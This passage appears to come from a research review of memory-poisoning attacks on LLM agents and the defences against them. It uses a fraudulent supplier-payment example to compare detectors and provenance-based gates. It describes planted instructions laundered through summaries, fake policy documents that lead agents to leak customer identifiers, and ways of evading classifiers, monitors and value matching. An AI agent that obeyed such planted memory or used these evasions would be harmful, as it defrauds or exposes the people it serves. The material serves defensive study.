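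The paper tested only these two settings of the trust weight, so its claim that no setting works rests partly on arithmetic. The margin must exceed 0.32 to rank the planted passages below the genuine evidence. But a correct answer labeled untrusted would then also need to beat competing trusted memories by more than 0.32 in similarity. Similarity can't exceed 1, so evidence that was 0.32 less similar than the planted text had a similarity of at most 0.68. Even at 0.68, an untrusted answer would be among the 15 memories returned only if the fifteenth-best trusted memory had a similarity below 0.36, which is unlikely in a long history about related subjects.

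For the furniture maker, the higher weight could hide a genuine e-mail from Norvale about its new account, even from an employee who only wanted to know whether Norvale had written. *Utility Under Attack* suggests limiting the number of untrusted search results. This would leave room for the e-mail without letting planted text fill the results, but the author hasn't built or tested it.

### Watching what the agent does next

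A detector can also ignore the entry and watch the agent's actions. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a detector that searches the log of tool calls for cases where the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends data out. If the agent can get the planted text only through a search tool, every successful attack must leave this pattern. The pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks where that condition held.

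When an agent loads its memory automatically, as HERMES does, the log of tool calls doesn't include the retrieval. In a test on GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent called a search tool, but none of the 57 when its memory loaded automatically. Existing logging standards let developers add these automatic retrievals to the log.

But even a complete log isn't enough to distinguish attacks from ordinary work. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to the colleague produces the same pattern as an attack. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 10 sessions in 1,000 were attacks, the lowest of those rates would produce about 245 false alarms. Leong calculates that at most 3.85% of the alarms would then be real. The payments agent looks up an account before every payment, so a version of the detector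 for payments would flag every payment.

An earlier version of the paper recommended using this detector as a first filter, followed by a check of the recipient. The current version withdraws that advice. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate business e-mails to outside addresses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%.

The paper also reports a classifier that separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The memory was already poisoned in all of these sessions, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can find attacks among normal sessions.

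### A planted policy that looks like a fault in the model

If no detector raises an alarm, investigators may notice the attack only through its effects. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepare financial reports and share a document store. An attacker uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy and contains an instruction to include customer identification numbers in board reports. The firm's real rules forbid this. The store doesn't preserve where the document came from, so in later sessions the agents retrieve it as company guidance and follow it. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents cited the document in their written reasoning as the authority for including the numbers.

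This is laundering through storage, since an ordinary upload gains the status of company policy with its wording unchanged. Four safety classifiers examined the text when it entered the store, when the agents retrieved it, and when they wrote the report. The classifiers detected nothing at any checkpoint (510 checkpoints according to the paper's abstract, 508 according to its body). The same classifiers flagged every entry from the earlier attacks MINJA and AgentPoison.

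The researchers designed their documents to pass such filters, so the zero result shows that some documents can evade the classifiers, but not how often the classifiers would miss a typical attack. A-MemGuard missed half of the planted documents and rejected 80% of legitimate compliance documents, a rejection rate that a firm could hardly tolerate.

Ahad and colleagues then used a published tool to diagnose 64 failures caused by the planted documents. The tool attributed all 64 to the model. It is right about 53.5% of the time on ordinary failures, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call this the Misattribution Gap. A firm that trusts the diagnosis will retrain the model and leave the document in place, and the violation will return.

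They also prove that a poisoned agent's session logs could be identical to those of a misaligned model with a clean memory. The result holds for logs, but they extend it to all testing of the model, which seems too strong. If the same model behaves properly with an empty memory, that is good evidence that the memory is at fault.

Their own diagnostic test works on a similar idea, checking whether the output would have been different without a given entry. It identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms, while a method that examined the documents' content identified none of the responsible entries. But an investigator can use the test only after noticing something wrong.

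They also propose monitoring for documents that appear in unusually many searches. This separated planted from legitimate documents perfectly in their test, and they argue that an attacker can't make a document appear in fewer searches without weakening the attack. That makes sense for a false policy meant to affect every report, but a false note about Norvale needs to be retrieved only once, just before a payment.

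### Comparing the results

The detectors can't be ranked by the figures in these studies, because the attacks differ and the percentages count different things. Dabirsiaghi's 77% is the share of laundering cases caught, while Louck's 25.9% is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action. An agent may also ignore a bad entry that the detector missed, so a low attack success rate can occur even with a poor detector. The false-alarm rates have different units too. Even if a detector wrongly demotes only 2% of claims, a summary with fifty legitimate claims would have one demoted on average.

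| What the detector inspects | Attack in the test | Result | Effect on legitimate work | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent malice, scored by a model | Laundered entries | 25.9% succeeded at threshold 75 | None of 27 actions blocked | Text that reads as harmless |
| Five signals in the wording (SENTINEL) | FARMA's original entries | 0 to 6% succeeded | 0 of 326 entries rejected, but 33% of operations blocked in a later test | Rewording |
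| The user's original messages | Forged approvals in summaries | 77% caught | 2% of claims demoted | Probably the user's own wording |
| The origin label, in search ranking | False answers | No measurable help at the default weights | Genuine untrusted evidence disappears at the higher weight | Text close to the question |
| The log of tool calls | Planted instructions to send data out | Every successful attack left the pattern if the agent had to call a search tool | 24.7 to 57.6% of harmless sessions flagged | Automatic loading of memory |

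*Proof-of-Execution Memory* allows a fairer comparison, because it tests several defences on the same forged notes. These are its results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Original forgeries that succeeded | Reworded forgeries that succeeded | Legitimate work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Detector for unusual wording | 78% | 85% | 100% |
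| Signatures | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Repeating the safety step every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checking a log of completed steps (the paper's own defence) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeating the safety step scores 0% because the study defines legitimate work as skipping a step that the agent really has completed. The agent can still finish its task, but it has to do the check again. That would waste a lot of time on routine lookups, but the furniture maker might gladly telephone Norvale a second time about a change of bank account.

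## Does fixing an entry's authority by its origin stop laundering, and what does it cost?

In several recent designs, software labels each text with its source when it arrives and gives every derived entry the label of its least trusted source. These designs don't try to recognize bad entries. Instead, they require independent confirmation before an untrusted value can be used in a consequential action. The payments agent can therefore rewrite the Norvale note any number of times without changing whether it may pay the account.

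Louck traces the idea of fixing an entry's authority by its origin to integrity rules that Kenneth Biba wrote for computer systems in 1977, under which less trusted data may not raise the trust of anything else. The confirmation step resembles the separation of duties in commercial systems, where no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone.

### How TMA-NM handles the Norvale payment

Louck's design is called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). "Non-malleable" means that an attacker can't raise an entry's authority by getting it rewritten or repeated. A monitor made of ordinary code outside the model controls what the agent writes, retrieves and does. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own entries may inform an answer but not justify an action, and untrusted outside content has no authority. An entry derived from others gets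 the lowest authority among its sources.

On 3 March the monitor labels the web note as untrusted. The merged line of 15 March inherits that label, although it reads like a payment instruction. On 28 March the agent proposes a payment to the account ending 4471, and the monitor applies this rule:

$\text{allow}(a) \iff U = \emptyset \ \text{ or } \ |C| \geq 2 \ \text{ or the user has freshly authorized } a$

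Here $a$ is the proposed action, and $U$ is the set of retrieved untrusted entries that support the action's key value, in this case the account number. $C$ is the set of independent trusted principals that confirm the value. A principal is a party with its own authenticated identity, such as the firm's supplier register or a bank's account-checking service.

The merged line is in $U$, so the monitor looks for two principals. The trade directory and the forum post don't count, because both are untrusted. If the register still lists Norvale's old account, the bank service is the only principal that could confirm the new one, so the monitor refuses the payment unless an employee authorizes it.

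The employee's authorization is a single-use token that specifies the tool, the account, the amount, the time and a one-time number. If the employee approves a payment of €2,400 to the account ending 4471, the agent can't use it to pay a different account or pay twice. Confirmation by two principals raises the authority of the entry itself, but a token authorizes only one payment, so April's invoice would need a new token.

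### What the model checker showed

Louck checked theorems T2 and T3 about TMA-NM on the same small three-slot model as T1, with a threshold of two principals. According to T2, if the monitor doesn't bind origins when the agent writes an entry, the model can reach a state where an untrusted entry causes an action without confirmation. According to T3, the complete design doesn't allow this in any of its 3,270 reachable states.

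Louck describes T2 as showing that origin labels are necessary within the model. This is a narrow sense of "necessary", because a gate that refused every consequential action would be safe without any labels.

T3 is close to a restatement of the rule. The model allows an action only if it meets the condition that defines safety, so the action step can't violate that condition. The check is still useful because it confirms that no other step, such as a paraphrase, changes a field the rule depends on. Louck also verified that any single step from a state that meets a set of safety conditions leads to another state that meets them, and argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. That general claim doesn't yet have a fully machine-checked proof.

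### The benchmark on eight models

In Louck's benchmark, laundering attacks succeeded in 68% of runs on undefended agents and in no runs on agents with TMA-NM. Louck tested TMA-NM in 192 runs for each of the three laundering routes, so the true success rate for any one route could still be as high as 2%. The table includes Louck's other tests.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Attacks that succeeded with TMA-NM |
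|---|---|---|
| Laundered entries | 68% | 0 of 576 |
| Direct attacks | 84% | 0 of 192 |
| Blatant, disguised and falsely confirmed entries, without laundering | 31.2% | 0 of 4,032 |
| Reproductions of four published attacks | 38.2% | 0 of 1,152 |
| An agent that looks up values over several steps | 61.7% | 0 of 128 |
| An agent that uses Mem0, on six models | 50.0% | 0 of 96 |

Louck then removed parts of the design one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the confirmation rule, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The labels therefore stop the attacks, and the confirmation rule recovers legitimate work that the labels would otherwise block. Removing the log of decisions changed neither attack success nor task completion, since the log only helps people audit the monitor afterwards.

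The Mem0 test is useful because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The labels survived because the monitor keeps them and the number of confirmations in its own record, outside Mem0's text. TMA-NM allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. The test used only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones, so it shows that the labels can survive in a real product but is weak evidence about the range of work a firm would give its agent.

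### What the zero depends on

If every untrusted entry has the right label and the monitor can tell which entries supplied a value, TMA-NM's rule blocks the attack whatever the model does, without estimating how suspicious an entry is. The zeros therefore follow from the design and its assumptions. The main uncertainty is whether a working system would get the labels right.

Summaries are the hardest case. To label the merged Norvale line correctly, the monitor needs a record that the web note was among the model's sources. In the benchmark, TMA-NM used an "effective origin" that stayed with the entry through the paraphrase, while the stand-in for a lineage check lost its link at that step. This difference in information explains much of the gap between TMA-NM's 0% and the stand-in's 47%.

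A working monitor could get this information by giving each new entry the lowest label of anything in the context window. This is very close to *MemLineage*'s coarse method and would likewise label too many entries as untrusted. Louck writes that a lineage scheme with origin labels that rewriting can't raise would be an instance of TMA-NM, so this part of the disagreement is largely about names.

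Another of Louck's baselines represents CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track the trust level of data within a single session. The baseline assumes that stored memory is clean, so it let through as many attacks as having no defence. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival design, objects that this failure applies only to the configuration Louck tested. The benchmark is good evidence that an agent shouldn't treat its memory as clean, but weaker evidence that TMA-NM would beat a well-built alternative.

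Jiang and colleagues also found a sound rule that the code failed to enforce. A defence supplied with the Trojan Hippo benchmark was supposed to block outgoing mail once the agent had read untrusted content, but with the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups. The e-mail search tool recorded the untrusted read in one component, while the code that guarded outgoing mail checked another. TMA-NM's monitor could fail in the same way if a developer forgot to connect one tool.

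#### Compromised tools and shared sources

Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over principals that confirm values, using three models:

| Principals that the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |
| Two that share a domain, when the monitor only counts them | 2 | 67% |
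| Two that share a domain, when the monitor checks for this | 2 | 0% |

The zero for one compromised principal depends on confirmation, which the rule requires only when an untrusted entry supports the value. If an attacker changes Norvale's account in the supplier register and the agent reads it from there, $U$ is empty and the payment goes ahead without confirmation. Louck acknowledges that values from a trusted tool need no confirmation. The two-principal requirement therefore limits the harm from a compromised tool that confirms a value, but not from one that supplies it.

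TMA-NM has a similar gap in the document search of 20 March. The monitor labels a tool's output as untrusted if the agent passes untrusted arguments or entries into the call, so TMA-NM reliably stops an echo when the untrusted text enters this way. Otherwise, the label depends on whether the firm has put the tool on its list of trusted tools. That would be the case on 20 March, because the agent would pass in only a search phrase and the tool itself would find the copied web page on the shared drive.

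The check for shared domains also depends on good records. Louck counts two principals as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no common data source. If the register contained a number copied from the web page and the accounting system later imported that number, the two would appear to confirm each other unless somebody had recorded the import.

#### Pasted text and biased answers

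TMA-NM labels everything in the user's prompt as "user". An employee who pastes Norvale's notice into a message therefore gives the account number in it the authority to receive a payment. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* states that its defence also counts pasted text as the user's. Jiang and colleagues instead treat pasted text as untrusted, which requires an interface that can distinguish pasting from typing.

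The monitor also doesn't stop untrusted entries from influencing answers, and Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM. An answer can also lead to an action. If an employee asks for Norvale's account number, reads "4471" in the answer and tells the agent to pay that account, the employee unknowingly launders the number, because it comes back with the user's label.

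Finally, the monitor has to work out which entry supplied a value. In the test of blatant, disguised and falsely confirmed entries, Louck's software did this by matching text. An attacker could evade this by disguising an account number, or by putting half of it on each of two pages and letting the model join them. Louck leaves tracking values through this kind of reasoning to future work.

### A firewall that needs a recorded confirmation

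Xu and colleagues call their defence the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. It applies the inheritance rule to each claim in an entry separately:

$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min_i \, \text{auth}(o_i)$

Here $q$ is one claim, such as an account number, and the $o_i$ are the sources that support it. The claim can't have more authority than the least authoritative of them unless the platform has recorded a confirmation. In the merged Norvale line, an employee's delivery instructions could keep their authority while the account number keeps only the web page's authority.

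The firewall has six levels: unknown, outside content, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Looking something up requires only an entry at the outside-content level, and opening a saved workflow requires one at the user-history level. Payments, outgoing messages, deletions and password changes require a user-confirmed entry. This is stricter than TMA-NM, because even a number from the supplier register can't support a payment until a user confirms it.

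To find the entries behind a payment, the software first uses any entry numbers the agent cites, then looks for stored entries about the same account. If several match, it uses the lowest level. If the match is unclear or missing, it considers every retrieved entry. A confirmed note about another supplier therefore can't lend its authority to the Norvale account.

In the synthetic cases, the authorization gate alone stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate action, because ordinary summaries don't contain the confirmation record it checks for. The full firewall stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. A simpler version, which kept the provenance and filtered entries by it but had no gate, did the same in all four settings where Xu and colleagues tested it. The ablations are therefore good evidence that summaries have to preserve provenance, but they don't show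 that the gate improves on filtering by provenance.

The perfect score for legitimate actions also covers a narrow range of cases, because every legitimate high-risk case included the confirmation record that the firewall checks for. In the AgentDojo cases, the agent completed all 24 legitimate actions with the firewall but only 1 of 24 without a defence. A gate can only block actions, so the improvement must come from differences in the memory that the agent received.

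Xu and colleagues then damaged the records in cases built from real AgentDojo runs:

| Fault | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Provenance missing in 20% of cases | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing in 20% of cases | 0% | 78.4% |
| 20 distracting entries added, with only 10 entries retrieved | 0% | 79.4% |
| Confirmation forged in 10% of cases | 8.8% | 100% |
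| Action wrongly labelled as read-only in 10% of cases | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records block some of the firm's legitimate work, and false records let attacks through at roughly the rate at which records are corrupted. This is a sensible way for a payment system to fail, but it makes the confirmation records and risk labels obvious targets.

### Giving the check only the user's own messages

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* protects a different record, what the user has said in the current session. Its witnessed-request gate lets the agent read the summary but gives the model that writes the Progent policy only the user's original messages and output from tools the developer has chosen to trust.

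When a message arrives, the software attaches a witness, a code that it computes from the message with a secret key. At compaction, it copies the witnessed messages word for word and signs the ordered list. Before a model writes the next policy, the gate makes three checks:

- Each message must have a valid witness. Otherwise an attacker could insert text that only looks like a user message.
- The messages must be in the signed order. Otherwise an attacker could reuse February's genuine instruction to pay Norvale.
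- The number of messages must match the number received. Otherwise an attacker could leave out the latest one, such as "cancel the Norvale payment".

If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy that permits no tool calls. An attacker who tampers with the records can therefore stop a payment but can't redirect it. Origin labels alone would not reveal the missing cancellation, because every message still on the list would have the right label.

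The researchers reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest user message | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| The gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
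| The gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. A count of zero in 40 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Presenting the summary as a tool result worked almost as well as the gate here, but it hides the user's earlier instructions from the policy writer. In the landlord test, policies written from the follow-up message alone left the recipient unrestricted in every session.

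The gate's advantage is clearer when the gate itself is attacked. The researchers tried each of eight ways of copying, moving or removing records on 76 banking transcripts, and the gate never accepted an altered list in the 608 trials. A simpler filter, which removes anything marked as a summary, let through the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes, but it accepted old and transplanted messages that came back through a file the agent could write to. If the software keeps the user's messages where the agent can't write, the simpler filter is probably enough.

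The text-only bound still applies to any value the user leaves for a document to supply. When the agent read the summary, five or six of the gate's 40 policies would have allowed the attacker's action because the user's request hadn't specified a recipient.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

PerMIT, the design by Jiang and colleagues, separates trusted from untrusted data before the main model reads it. One model plans the work and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and returns a placeholder instead of the text. In the supplier case, the planning model would receive a placeholder in place of Norvale's new account number.

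If the planning model puts the placeholder into a payment, a gate shows a person or a verifying model the exact number, its source and the user's original instruction. Approval creates a trusted copy and leaves the original entry untrusted. All tool output starts untrusted, so the document search of 20 March would not give the web page extra authority.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and check the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user approved for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same typed input, starting state and random choices but different untrusted content:

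$\text{DT}(\rho_1) = \text{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \text{Beh}(\rho_1) = \text{Beh}(\rho_2)$

$\text{DT}$ is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and $\text{Beh}$ is the planning model's observable behaviour. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, so hidden text can influence it only through what the gate displays. This guarantee covers both answers and actions, unlike TMA-NM's. But a misleading passage that a reviewer has approved can influence the agent like any other text.

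The Lean proofs cover one user and runs of any length, but they are about a model of the system and can't show that a product's code matches it. Action Integrity also assumes that approval means the user intends the value for that tool, but a language model acting as reviewer may approve something the user would have refused.

On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when the agent's own model or a small separate model reviewed the requests. But a gate that approved everything also stopped every attack on two of the four main models and 90% on the other two, so most attacks failed for reasons other than the reviewer's judgement. Jiang and colleagues note that the second model sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack before any review. The results support the separation as a whole, but they show little about how well a reviewer would recognize a convincing false account number.

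### What the designs cost

The checks take little computing time. Louck's monitor takes about 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a language-model judge, and the witnessed-request gate takes less than half a millisecond per request. The main drawbacks are extra confirmations and delayed work.

Louck's report that TMA-NM has "full legitimate utility" doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because that 100% counts only legitimate actions that enough trusted principals have confirmed. The benchmark separately measures legitimate actions that rely on an untrusted source and have no such confirmation. The undefended agent carried out all of these automatically, and TMA-NM carried out none. Louck counts them as requests for a one-time confirmation and not as blocked actions, which is reasonable if somebody is available to answer.

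In another test, with the threshold at two, TMA-NM automatically allowed every legitimate action with two or more confirming principals and none with only one. How much human review a firm would need therefore depends on how often two independent sources exist for a routine value, which Louck has not measured. If Norvale really had changed banks, the bank service might confirm the new account, but the furniture maker's register would still list the old one, so an employee would have to step in. A careful accounts department would want that anyway. An agent that orders from new suppliers or writes to unfamiliar addresses would need help much more often, because most of the values it uses come from outside.

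Jiang and colleagues' results give some idea of how often a stricter design asks for approval. PerMIT's gate received 98 to 125 requests over 120 harmless checks, depending on the models, or about one per check. When the four main models reviewed their own requests, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of the legitimate ones, while the small reviewer models rejected 8% to 32%. For an agent running on Kimi-K2.5, PerMIT's overall utility score was 90 when every approval was correct, 89 when Kimi reviewed its own requests, and 50 with one of the small reviewers.

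A firm can reduce the number of requests by letting each approval cover more, but a mistaken approval then does more harm:

| Design | When an account number can support a payment | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | It comes from the user or a trusted tool, or two independent principals confirm it | One payment of a stated amount |
| Xu and colleagues' firewall | A recorded user confirmation covers it | The same user, account and type of action |
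| Witnessed-request gate | The policy written from the user's messages allows it | No separate approval, since the messages set the policy |
| PerMIT | The user typed it or approved it for the payment tool | Any later payment to the same account |

If an employee approves the false account once under PerMIT, the agent can later pay any amount into it without asking. Under TMA-NM, the agent would have to ask again next month, which gives the employee another chance to notice the fraud but also another routine request to click through. Xu and colleagues say they did not measure fatigue from repeated confirmations, and they exclude attackers who trick a user into giving a genuine confirmation.

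PerMIT can also share approvals between users. Once enough people have approved an item for a given tool, others can use the item with that tool without reviewing it themselves. In a simulation with 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 required approvals, or 38%. It would help most with knowledge that many people use, such as how to fix a common fault, and less with Norvale's account number, which few other firms would have any reason to review.
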